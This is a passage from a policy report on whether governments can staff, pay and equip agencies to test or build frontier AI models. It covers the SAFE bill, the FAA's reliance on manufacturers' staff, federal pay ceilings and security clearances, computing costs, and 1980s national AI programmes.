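Testing before internal use is a large improvement on the present system, which mostly covers products about to launch. The SAFE bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, so the regulator could forbid a lab from fully automating the development of its next model.

The proposal needs far more evaluators than the government has. Placing ten in each of five labs would cost about $17.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a person, more than CAISI's whole budget. Embedded evaluators might also come to identify with the people they work beside every day, as critics have long said of the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Rotating evaluators between labs and having a second team in the agency review their findings would both help.

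The SAFE bill's timing is also a problem. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could halt models but would lack the evaluators to determine which ones to halt. None of the three bills had become law by early December, and SAFE was the only one with sponsors from both parties. The new Congress may be more receptive. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills.

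### What happened when aviation relied on company staff

American aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' employees for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards, but it authorises some of a company's engineers to check designs on its behalf. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all this work itself. The company's engineers also know the aircraft better than officials do.

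The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can go wrong. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, then made it more powerful late in development. Key FAA staff didn't know about the change when they decided what training pilots needed. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at manufacturers, and made it easier to punish managers who pressured them.

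A regulator can sometimes delegate. Commercial flying in the United States became extremely safe under this system. But the FAA could delegate so much because it also had thousands of its own staff, compulsory accident reporting, the power to ground aircraft and an independent agency to investigate crashes. Even with these safeguards, it failed to catch a serious deception.

CAISSI has very few of the advantages that aviation regulators have. A new aircraft design may stay in service for decades, which gives regulators time to learn from experience, while a leading AI model may be out of date within a year. Crashes are also much harder to hide than a failed test on a lab's own servers. If the United States relies on company-chosen auditors under the Accord before it builds its own expertise, it will copy the weakest part of aviation regulation without the parts that usually make it work.

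## Whether governments can hire the people

Governments rely on company staff and private auditors partly because they struggle to hire experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He is right, and Congress could change the pay rules with a single law, but several other obstacles would remain.

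### The pay gap

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each and a supplement for expensive areas. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, by the head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), gives the maximum General Schedule salary in 2026 as $197,200, even in the most expensive cities (Kupor, 2025). In the Dallas area, NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* shows the same $197,200 for the top three steps of the highest grade. Without the ceiling, the usual increments would take the last step to about $209,000.

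Some agencies have their own pay systems, but these don't necessarily allow higher salaries. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has one that replaces the 15 grades with five broad bands. The top band for professional staff also stops at $197,200, according to the department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026).

Agencies can pay more for senior technical and scientific posts. The salary limit for these posts is $228,000 at agencies with a certified system for appraising staff and $209,600 at others. With bonuses and other payments, someone in one of these posts at an agency with a certified system can receive up to $292,300 a year, the vice president's official salary.

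The higher salaries bring extra restrictions on employees who leave. Anyone whose basic pay reaches $197,220, which is $20 above the General Schedule ceiling, generally can't lobby their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving. A well-paid CAISSI scientist who went back to a lab therefore couldn't argue the lab's case to former colleagues during that year. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it makes the job less attractive to someone who plans to return to industry.

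Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays about as much as the American ceiling allows. Its *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advert offers packages from £65,000 to £145,000 (about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound). More than half of the top package, £76,230, is a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary of £68,770. The allowance lets AISI pay specialists more without raising the ordinary civil-service scale.

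Other British AI posts have stayed on that scale. In July 2025 the government advertised for someone to make deals with AI companies for its new sovereign AI unit, at £67,250 to £79,440. Sifted's *UK offers ‘laughable’ £80k salary for leading role in AI sovereignty plan* (2025) quotes technology executives who thought the salary was far too low. The science department, which also runs AISI, replied that it fitted the department's long-established pay structure. A week or so earlier the government had offered up to £200,000 for other technology jobs. The government can evidently pay specialists well, but it doesn't do so consistently.

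Typical pay at private labs is harder to establish. Employers in California have to give a salary range in job adverts, but the range leaves out shares, which may be worth more than the salary. In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. It puts yearly pay packages at anywhere from $1 million to tens of millions of dollars, but only for top frontier researchers.

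A few offers are even higher. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses. He was complaining about a competitor that wanted his staff, and the figure is a poor guide to what a government would have to pay a good model tester.

### What 100 researchers would cost

Suppose a government wanted 100 researchers, roughly the number of technical staff at AISI. The table includes only pay. It uses the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for 2026 and an assumed federal budget of about $7 trillion a year. The $1 million salary is a round number for a researcher with excellent offers, not an estimate of the average.

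| Pay per researcher | Yearly cost of 100 | Compared with CAISSI's budget | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's top package (about $193,000) | $19.3 million | 1.9 times | 0.0003% |
| General Schedule ceiling ($197,200) | $19.7 million | 2 times | 0.0003% |
| $1 million | $100 million | 10 times | 0.0014% |

CAISI's budget limits its hiring more than the federal pay ceiling does. Its $10 million would pay 50 people at the ceiling, with nothing left for computing, offices or pensions. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee, including overheads, it would cover 28. The unit had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025. If Congress abolished the ceiling but left the budget unchanged, hiring ten researchers at $1 million each would use all of it.

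A bigger budget would change this. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write CAISSI's duties into law, thinks the unit will eventually need about $100 million a year. That would pay for 285 people at $350,000 each, but pay law would still prevent CAISSI from offering any of them $1 million. It would then be the main limit on hiring, at least for the most sought-after researchers.

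The United States can afford either sum. Even $100 million is only $1 in every $70,000 that the federal government spends. The Institute for Law & AI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and probably impossible under the current pay ceilings. The institute is right about the ceilings but overstates the expense. Three hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost less than 0.005% of federal spending. The difficulty is political, because members of Congress would have to explain why a model tester earned more than twice the president's $400,000 salary.

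Labs could also respond by raising their own offers. Paying 100 more researchers $1 million each would have cost Anthropic about 0.2% of its annualised revenue in May 2026. A government that competed on salary alone might mostly raise the salaries of the people it wanted to hire.

How much this matters depends on what the government wants to do. AISI shows that a testing body can attract capable people for less than $200,000 each, although British salaries are generally lower, so that sum is more competitive there than it would be in San Francisco. A public laboratory that tried to build a frontier model would need more researchers, including many of the same ones the private labs are competing to hire. Employing a thousand of them at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year. A rich country could also afford that, but it could pay those salaries only if its pay law allowed them.

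### Months to hire, and longer to clear

AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In the United States, even the faster routes into government routinely take three to six months. The Institute for Law & AI compares three of these faster routes, all of which skip the usual open competition.

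| Route | Who can join | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the home employer or both | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody | Can't do the work of regular staff |
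| Schedule A appointment | Usually anyone | The agency, on the General Schedule | The type for critical needs lasts at most 60 days in a year |

The hiring itself is also difficult. The study's interviewees described personnel teams that were understaffed even in normal times and knew too little about AI to judge applicants. Some good AI safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so an official who screens for doctorates could reject them before anyone with technical expertise sees the application.

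A tester may then need a security clearance to work with classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and past colleagues. Someone who already has a clearance can still wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it.

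Drug use is another obstacle. Taking an illegal drug in the year before applying often disqualifies a candidate, and marijuana counts even in states that have legalised it. Some agencies tolerate almost no earlier use, while others overlook anything more than a few years old, so a researcher may have trouble predicting the result.

A temporary clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so tightly that its holder can do little useful work. One interviewee said the Defense Department had recently begun to issue temporary clearances within days or weeks. If other agencies could do the same safely, they would remove one of the worst delays without spending much, since a first Top Secret clearance costs the agency only a little over $5,000.

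Citizenship is a harder problem. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, and most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Many have since become citizens, but the rule still excludes a large number who already work in American labs. Britain is more flexible, and the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Even so, the research post advertised at up to £145,000 needed a clearance that normally requires two years of UK residence.

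One answer is to separate the work that requires a clearance from the work that doesn't. Testing whether a model resists misuse, for example, often doesn't require classified information, so a foreign researcher could do it. An agency could reserve its cleared citizens for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

### Company shares and staff loans

Labs pay staff much of their compensation in shares, and American law makes it a crime for officials to play a substantial part in decisions that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Unvested shares can also create a conflict of interest.

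Suppose a researcher has $2 million of Anthropic shares, half of them vested and half due to vest over the next few years. To test Anthropic's models for CAISI, she would normally have to sell the vested shares, and she would probably forfeit the rest when she left the company. That $1 million loss equals about five years' pay at the General Schedule ceiling, before counting the cut in salary. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November should make vested shares easier to sell, but it won't help with the unvested shares that employees would forfeit.

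The law allows a partial exception for "special government employees", who serve no more than 130 days in a year. They can keep their company salary while they work for the government. The criminal ban on decisions that affect their own finances still applies, so a part-time official with OpenAI shares couldn't decide what to do about an OpenAI model.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can lend a professor to the government and keep paying their normal salary, which gets around the pay ceiling. A charitable foundation can cover the cost. But the act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, so labs can't lend staff this way. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to open the scheme to private firms with AI security experts, or to create a new power to hire those experts. The Defense Department already runs an exchange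 that takes people from companies.

The restriction makes sense because someone on loan from a lab expects to return to it, and might be helping to decide how the government treats that lab and its rivals. A loan seems reasonable for work such as securing government computers or cleaning up after a cyberattack, but it is a bad way to staff an agency that judges the lab's products.

### What the interviews can show

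Much of the evidence on these obstacles comes from the study's interviews with current and former officials and outside experts. Interviews are useful for explaining how a rule works in practice, such as why someone cleared by one agency can still be delayed at the next, but much worse for measuring how many people each rule keeps out. Several of the more specific claims come from a single person.

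The study also interviewed only people willing to talk. Officials from secretive agencies may have said less, and the study notes that outsiders can hardly estimate how much talent the NSA has. Researchers who turned down a government job would be the most useful people to interview, but even they might give a more flattering reason than money. The study presents its map of outside experts as a best guess and says only the government can fully assess its own gaps.

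It also deals only with US citizens who would serve for days, weeks or a few months in an emergency. The rules on shares and clearances apply to permanent staff too, but the case for short appointments doesn't show that governments should do without a permanent team.

### A reserve corps

The study's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, modelled loosely on the military reserves. Experts would get their clearances in advance, keep their normal jobs and train together perhaps twice a year. In a crisis, the government could call them up within days. They would serve as special government employees, so their companies could keep paying them.

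This would solve the speed problem, because the slow work would happen before the emergency. It might also stop agencies from competing for the same few people. Where the corps sits in government could affect who joins. Several frontier-lab researchers said they would be less willing to serve under the Department of Homeland Security because of its bureaucracy and the work it does, and that their colleagues would probably feel the same. The study also considers the White House, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. A corps at the White House would have prestige but might not outlast a change of president.

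A reserve corps would be least reliable when a leading lab caused the crisis. That lab would want its best people to stay and fix its own systems, and the government would have reason to distrust anyone it sent. Reservists from rival labs would also have conflicts of interest, and the affected lab might refuse to show them its trade secrets. Nonprofits, universities and federally funded research centres could supply some of the missing people. The corps would usefully supplement a permanent agency, but it couldn't supervise the labs from day to day.

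### What has worked

AISI changed how it recruited as well as what it paid. British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this, can allow exceptions when the government needs them. In 2024 AISI approached the Commission, and together they developed "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without open competition, provided it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the scheme and has since extended it to other organisations.

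The Commission regards this as a success but gives no figures for how many people AISI hired this way, how quickly, or how long they stayed. AISI's usual process for technical candidates still includes a skills assessment and two to four interviews, so it may be slower than the one-week standard in industry. The size and experience of AISI's technical team are better evidence.

Open competition exists to stop ministers from giving jobs to friends, and exemptions weaken that protection. To guard against this, Britain kept an outside regulator involved and published the more senior appointments. An American version would need similar safeguards, especially after the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director.

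Contractor-operated laboratories avoid some of these rules. Their scientists aren't federal employees, so the General Schedule doesn't apply to them, and federal conflict-of-interest rules don't apply in the same way. One official told the Institute for Law & AI that the national laboratories were less short of AI staff than other parts of government, and had more expertise than people realise, but also had trouble recruiting. The laboratories' pay is still limited, because the Energy Department covers most of their costs and can refuse any it considers unreasonable.

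Contractors also can't make decisions that belong to the state. A contractor-operated laboratory could test a model and report that it was dangerous, but a federal official would have to decide whether to block it. As with private auditors, the agency would still need some of its own experts to judge the results. The laboratory could then do most of the testing. Such a laboratory is probably the easiest way for the United States to employ a large public research team without rewriting pay rules for the whole civil service.

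Financial regulation offers another model. After hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress let the main banking regulators set their own pay outside the General Schedule. In 2002 it gave a similar power to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. These agencies still pay less than Wall Street, but they can compete for experienced examiners. Some also charge fees to the firms they supervise, so they don't need annual funding from Congress.

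A similar arrangement would suit CAISSI well. Congress could give it a separate pay scale and fund it through a compulsory fee on companies that train frontier models. The fee would have to be compulsory because it would fall on so few companies that any one of them could threaten the agency's budget by withholding its share.

Many people will also accept less money for work they care about. AISI tells applicants that they will have privileged access to leading models, large public computing resources, a route to senior decision-makers and a chance to publish. A lab can offer some of this, but not the chance to inspect its competitors' models. The Institute for Law & AI expects people at nonprofit research organisations to be easier to recruit, partly because they tend to be motivated by the public interest and to expect lower pay.

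Mission may matter more to researchers as the labs make them rich. Someone who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to take a government salary. But the appeal of the mission also depends on whether the agency seems to matter, and the administration sidelined CAISI for much of 2026. A researcher who wanted to affect policy could reasonably conclude that AISI was a better place to work.

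### Keeping them

Governments also need to keep the people they hire. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 specialists for an AI Corps, but some have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave with pay. The Pentagon's main AI office lost several senior leaders and technical staff in 2025. The administration also froze most federal hiring that year, with exemptions for national security and public safety.

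CAISI also lost two directors in 2026, but probably not over pay. Burns's appointment ended for political reasons, and the Commerce Department did not say why his successor, Chris Fall, resigned, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

Governments often don't know enough about their own staff to measure how well they retain AI specialists. Congress's audit office found in 2023 that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its AI workforce. Without a reliable count of its AI specialists, a department won't know what proportion leave each year, or whether higher pay would have persuaded them to stay.

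The administration started to recruit technologists on short terms while it was shrinking the rest of the workforce. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which planned to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Kratsios likewise wants CAISSI to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short terms make sense in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly, and researchers who would refuse a long-term pay cut may accept one for two years.

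Short terms only work if hiring is fast, though. If each job stays empty for six months between two-year tours, an agency with 100 posts will have 80 people on average. With a one-month gap, it will have 96. A recruit who waited a year after starting for a Top Secret clearance would spend half the tour without it. An agency that relies on tours needs to choose each replacement and start their clearance well before the current employee leaves. It also needs some permanent staff who remember what the labs promised two years ago.

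### If AI does the research

Governments might need fewer scarce specialists if AI systems could do more of the work. A model could write test software, try thousands of attacks on another model, and read the written reasoning that each test produces. Pay laws would then be less of an obstacle, because they limit what an agency can pay a person but not what it can spend on computing.

The labs would benefit too, possibly by more, because a lab can use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. If AI doubled the output of researchers everywhere, the agency would finish its existing tests faster, but the labs would also produce new models faster for it to test. If the labs had the better research tool first, the agency could fall further behind even if it kept all its staff. Access to the labs' internal models would then help a government more than hiring another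 dozen engineers.

Some governments already have part of this access. AISI has privileged access to leading companies' models, and American national laboratories have used OpenAI's models through a partnership. But a government that used a lab's model to examine that lab would have to trust the product it was testing. It could check the results with a competitor's model or an open-weight one, though these might be weaker or share the same faults.

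Someone would still have to decide what to test and to notice when an AI's convincing report was wrong. That takes the experienced people governments find hardest to hire, although an agency might need fewer of them. The agency would also need to spend much more on computing than the Institute for Progress's plan for CAISSI allowed.

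## Whether governments can match the money and computing power

Paying a thousand researchers $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, much less than the machines they use. The hardware in xAI's Colossus supercomputer was worth about $7 billion in early 2025, and the largest company sites are now roughly five times as powerful as the largest were then. A government that wants to build frontier models needs a machine on that scale, or access to someone else's.

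### Who owns the compute

Since 2019, companies have overtaken governments and universities as the main owners of the world's known AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to sort about 500 systems by owner. The public share fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in early 2025, while the companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Joint public and private owners held the rest. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the direction isn't in much doubt. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so most of the missing systems are probably private.

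The leading public machines have improved quickly, becoming 1.9 times as powerful each year, but the leading company machines have improved faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year. Over six years, that difference multiplies the ratio of company to public computing power by about eight.

The table gives each machine's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) needed to match it.

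| Machine | Owner | Date of figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | US Energy Department | 2019 | 3,500 |
| Frontier | US Energy Department | 2022 | 14,600 |
| El Capitan | US Energy Department | March 2025 | About 44,000 |
| Colossus 1 | xAI | March 2025 | 200,000 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | July 2026 (projected) | 1.1 million |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI, which measures chips at a different numerical precision from Pilz and colleagues, so the comparison is rough. On these numbers, a public machine would need about 25 times the computing power of El Capitan, the largest known public machine in early 2025, to match Colossus 2.

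Electricity use shows a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas at 824. The Frontier supercomputer needed 40 megawatts, and the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. About one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three could be wrong.

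The labs don't own all of these sites. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, and OpenAI uses Oracle's Abilene site. Two leading labs therefore do much of their work on other companies' machines, and in principle a government could do the same.

Most other governments start with far less computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China had 15%, and the European Union had about a seventeenth as much as the United States. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

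### What a Manhattan Project would cost now

The usual comparisons for a crash programme are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon. Each cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, equates 0.4% of GDP with $122 billion, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. Since then, prices have risen and the economy has grown, at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). If GDP is now about $32.5 trillion, 0.4% of it is $130 billion.

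Measuring the two programmes against federal spending gives somewhat different results, because the wartime government spent so much. The table again assumes a federal budget of $7 trillion. Its last column uses $730 billion, the middle of the range that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest in 2026.

| Yardstick | Peak share | Equivalent today | Compared with the four companies |
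|---|---|---|---|
| Either programme, share of GDP | 0.4% | $130 billion | 18% |
| Manhattan Project, share of federal spending | 1% | $70 billion | 10% |
| Apollo, share of federal spending | 2.2% | $154 billion | 21% |

The United States could afford any of these sums, but an Apollo-sized effort, at $130 billion a year, would spend only about a fifth of what four companies are already spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined forecast at $720–740 billion. The same companies invested $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026), so $130 billion would have equaled more than half of their spending two years ago.

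### How much of the money is for training

Only part of the $730 billion goes to training frontier models, and no company publishes how much. Amazon's spending also covers warehouses. According to Fitzgerald's figures, its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter, or 65%. If the same share held all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's planned $220 billion would go to the rest of the business. The companies' cloud divisions also run ordinary websites and company databases as well as AI. Much of the AI hardware is used to answer users' requests instead of training new models, and some of it is outside the United States.

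The sum also leaves out important spending by Oracle and by SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than twice the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending.

A government that only wanted to train a frontier model wouldn't have to match all this. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed, though this leaves out the experiments that come before a run. Based on their trend, the hardware for a leading machine would cost $14 billion in mid-2026, and the machine would have about half the capacity of Colossus 2. At the same price per chip-equivalent, hardware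 to match Colossus 2 would cost about $28 billion, and the building might add $10 billion.

That is less than a third of $130 billion, so the United States could buy such a machine and have plenty left for experiments, electricity and staff. A country with a tenth of America's GDP would find it much harder. At 0.4% of GDP, it would spend $13 billion a year and need nearly three years to buy one machine. By then, other companies would probably have surpassed it.

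### How large a national training run could be

Berg and Ho estimated that if the United States made AI a national project, it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. (A FLOP is an arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.) That run would use about 500 times as much computation as the largest run known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times as much as the one that produced GPT-4.

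They calculated this figure in two ways. The first assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that each year a dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before. The chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a low-precision number format that doubles their output. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The other calculation uses projected Nvidia sales in the United States instead of the budget, with chips depreciating over four years. The result is about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

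The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, the same share that all of NASA cost at its peak. Apollo alone peaked at half that share. With $130 billion a year, the first calculation gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still more than 100 times the compute used in the largest training run of mid-2025.

Both calculations assume ample political support, and the second assumes that the government combines most private AI compute in one project. If most of the country's AI chips were used for 100 days to train one model, they couldn't also run chatbots, coding tools and the business software that depends on them. The estimate leaves out the resulting economic losses, which may exceed the price of the chips.

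Spending since July 2025 makes the chip numbers look more plausible. Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, and the four companies alone are now spending three times that, though not all of it on chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later Epoch AI analysis, estimates worldwide sales at 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

But faster private spending also makes the government's money matter less. A budget of $244 billion would have equalled 59% of what the four companies invested in 2025, but only about a third of their 2026 total. Fitzgerald expects their investment to reach $1 trillion in 2027. A national project would therefore get most of its advantage from pooling the companies' machines. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about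 a year. A government could pool the machines with little new spending if it had the legal power or the companies agreed.

Electricity is a weaker part of the estimate. The 27 million chip-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought a single site could get this from gas plants already planned for 2027 if the government gave them priority. The largest site in November 2026 had about one gigawatt, and the largest planned site that Epoch AI lists will have about 2.3 in 2028. A single 7.4-gigawatt site by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely. Spreading the training run over several sites would avoid this problem, and Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained models this way.

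Engineers also need time, because they normally test a new training method at several intermediate sizes. A fault that is harmless in a small run can ruin a large one. A project that jumped straight to 500 times the previous record would risk an enormous amount of computing on untested methods.

### Having the money and getting the machines

Even the richest companies can't always spend as much as they want to. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A government that entered the market with $130 billion would face the same delays and push up prices for everyone, including itself.

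A public laboratory would also be placing its orders after the private companies. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned investment for the year. It had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that hadn't yet begun. Suppliers that have promised their output to Google would have to expand or break a contract to sell to a public laboratory.

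Companies have turned empty land into a working data centre in under two years, but power plants can take longer. Berg and Ho cite earlier Epoch AI work that found plants above three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. A state can speed up construction by granting permits faster or moving its own orders to the front of the queue, but the second method only shifts the delay to other buyers.

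Renting is the fastest way to get a large machine without forcing anyone to give one up. The government would pay for capacity as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and the cloud company would look after the hardware. Classified work would need a separate, secure part of the site. Finding a site that isn't already full is difficult. If a lab's contract expired and the government outbid it, the public project would gain the compute the lab lost, and the country would have no more chips than before. A government might want this if it thought private development was moving too fast, but then it should count the lab's loss as part of the policy.

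Requisition would have the same effect without the lab's or owner's consent. A government could get a working machine this way much sooner than by building one, if the law allowed it and enough of the people who ran the machine stayed.

Governments outside the United States also depend on American companies, which design most of the leading AI chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that the US government, which already restricts exports to China, could also block chips for other countries' projects if they threatened American dominance. France or India could fund a frontier machine and still need American permission to buy the best chips for it.

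### Yearly budgets and ageing chips

Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and agencies start preparing their requests more than a year before the money arrives. When Congress misses its deadline, agencies usually continue at the previous year's level and can't start new programmes. These delays are more tolerable for roads, which last for decades, than for AI hardware, which becomes outdated much sooner.

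Frontier was still the most powerful AI machine in the world in June 2023. By March 2025 it had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus. It remained useful for science, but nobody would have chosen it to train a frontier model. Since August 2024, the record for AI computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a machine that matched the record when officials ordered it would have about a tenth of the record computing power two years later.

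Hardware also needs regular replacement. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and Berg and Ho assume four for AI chips. A government with $130 billion of hardware would have to spend $22–33 billion a year to replace it, and more to keep up with the companies. Funding for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose and then fell quickly. A public AI laboratory whose funding followed the same pattern would have a leading machine for perhaps a year or two.

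If Congress provided three years of funding at once, an agency could sign a three-year contract for chips. Without that, American agencies generally can't promise money for later years, so a supplier with a choice of customers has good reason to prefer Google. A long commitment would also let a data-centre company borrow to build, because the company could show the bank a guaranteed customer. The government would then get new capacity without paying for all of it in advance.

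A long-term funding commitment would weaken Congress's control over spending. In February 1944, congressional leaders agreed to effectively unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project while knowing almost nothing about it. The project eventually cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the first estimate. Nobody could reasonably expect a peacetime Congress to accept those terms, and a long contract could also leave the government paying for the wrong chips. It would be better for the government to commit to buying a set amount of computing power each year, let the supplier replace the hardware, and require the price to fall as chips improve. Congress could review progress every year and pay a cancellation fee if it wanted to stop.

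Companies have financial limits too. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, was 70% lower in the year to September than in the year before. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also reports that Bank of America thinks big data-centre operators could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in. Epoch AI nonetheless concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

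If investors did lose patience, a government with money already set aside could rent or buy computing capacity cheaply from companies that had built too much. Public money would probably buy the most at that point, but an agency that had to wait for next year's appropriation might miss the chance.

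## What the record of public programmes shows

A government with plenty of money and chips could still use them badly. Past programmes give some idea of how likely that is, if we compare their aims, funding, staff and results, and the reasons for those results. The closest precedents date from the 1980s, when Japan, the United States and Britain funded AI research on a large scale.

### Three attempts at AI in the 1980s

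Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, hoping to overtake American computing. The project focused on parallel machines, which work on many parts of a problem at once, and logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The project alarmed Western governments. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain started the Alvey Programme.

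The Japanese money and staff figures in the table come from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The American figure comes from *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman's history of the programme. The British figures come from Cunningham and Gök's *The Impact of Policies to Support Collaboration*, which summarises an independent evaluation of Alvey.

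| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Alvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A new kind of computer that reasons by logic | Machines that see, hear, speak and think | A stronger British IT industry and research base |
| Money | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) over ten years | $1 billion over ten years | £200 million from the state and £150 million from companies, planned over five years |
| People | About 100 young engineers | Teams at many universities and companies | Over 300 projects, almost 200 of them joint between companies and universities |
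| Main failure | Industry didn't want the technology | No general machine intelligence | Few commercially successful products |
| Main legacy | Trained engineers | Parallel computing and speech recognition | Skilled researchers, and companies that worked with universities |

By 1992 the computer industry had moved away from the path MITI chose. A *New York Times* story from that June, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer makers had no use for what it produced. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The plan had looked sensible in 1982. Observers usually admired Japan's willingness to stick with a long-term plan, but here it meant that engineers spent ten years on technology that no longer had a market.

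Some specialists rated the FGCS project more highly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the engineers for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing hardware and software together, and for achieving large gains from parallel computing. But Shapiro (1992), who attended the same evaluation workshop, compared it in *Report* to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. Supporters of logic programming stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for an extension. Their praise may have been sincere, but they were hardly neutral.

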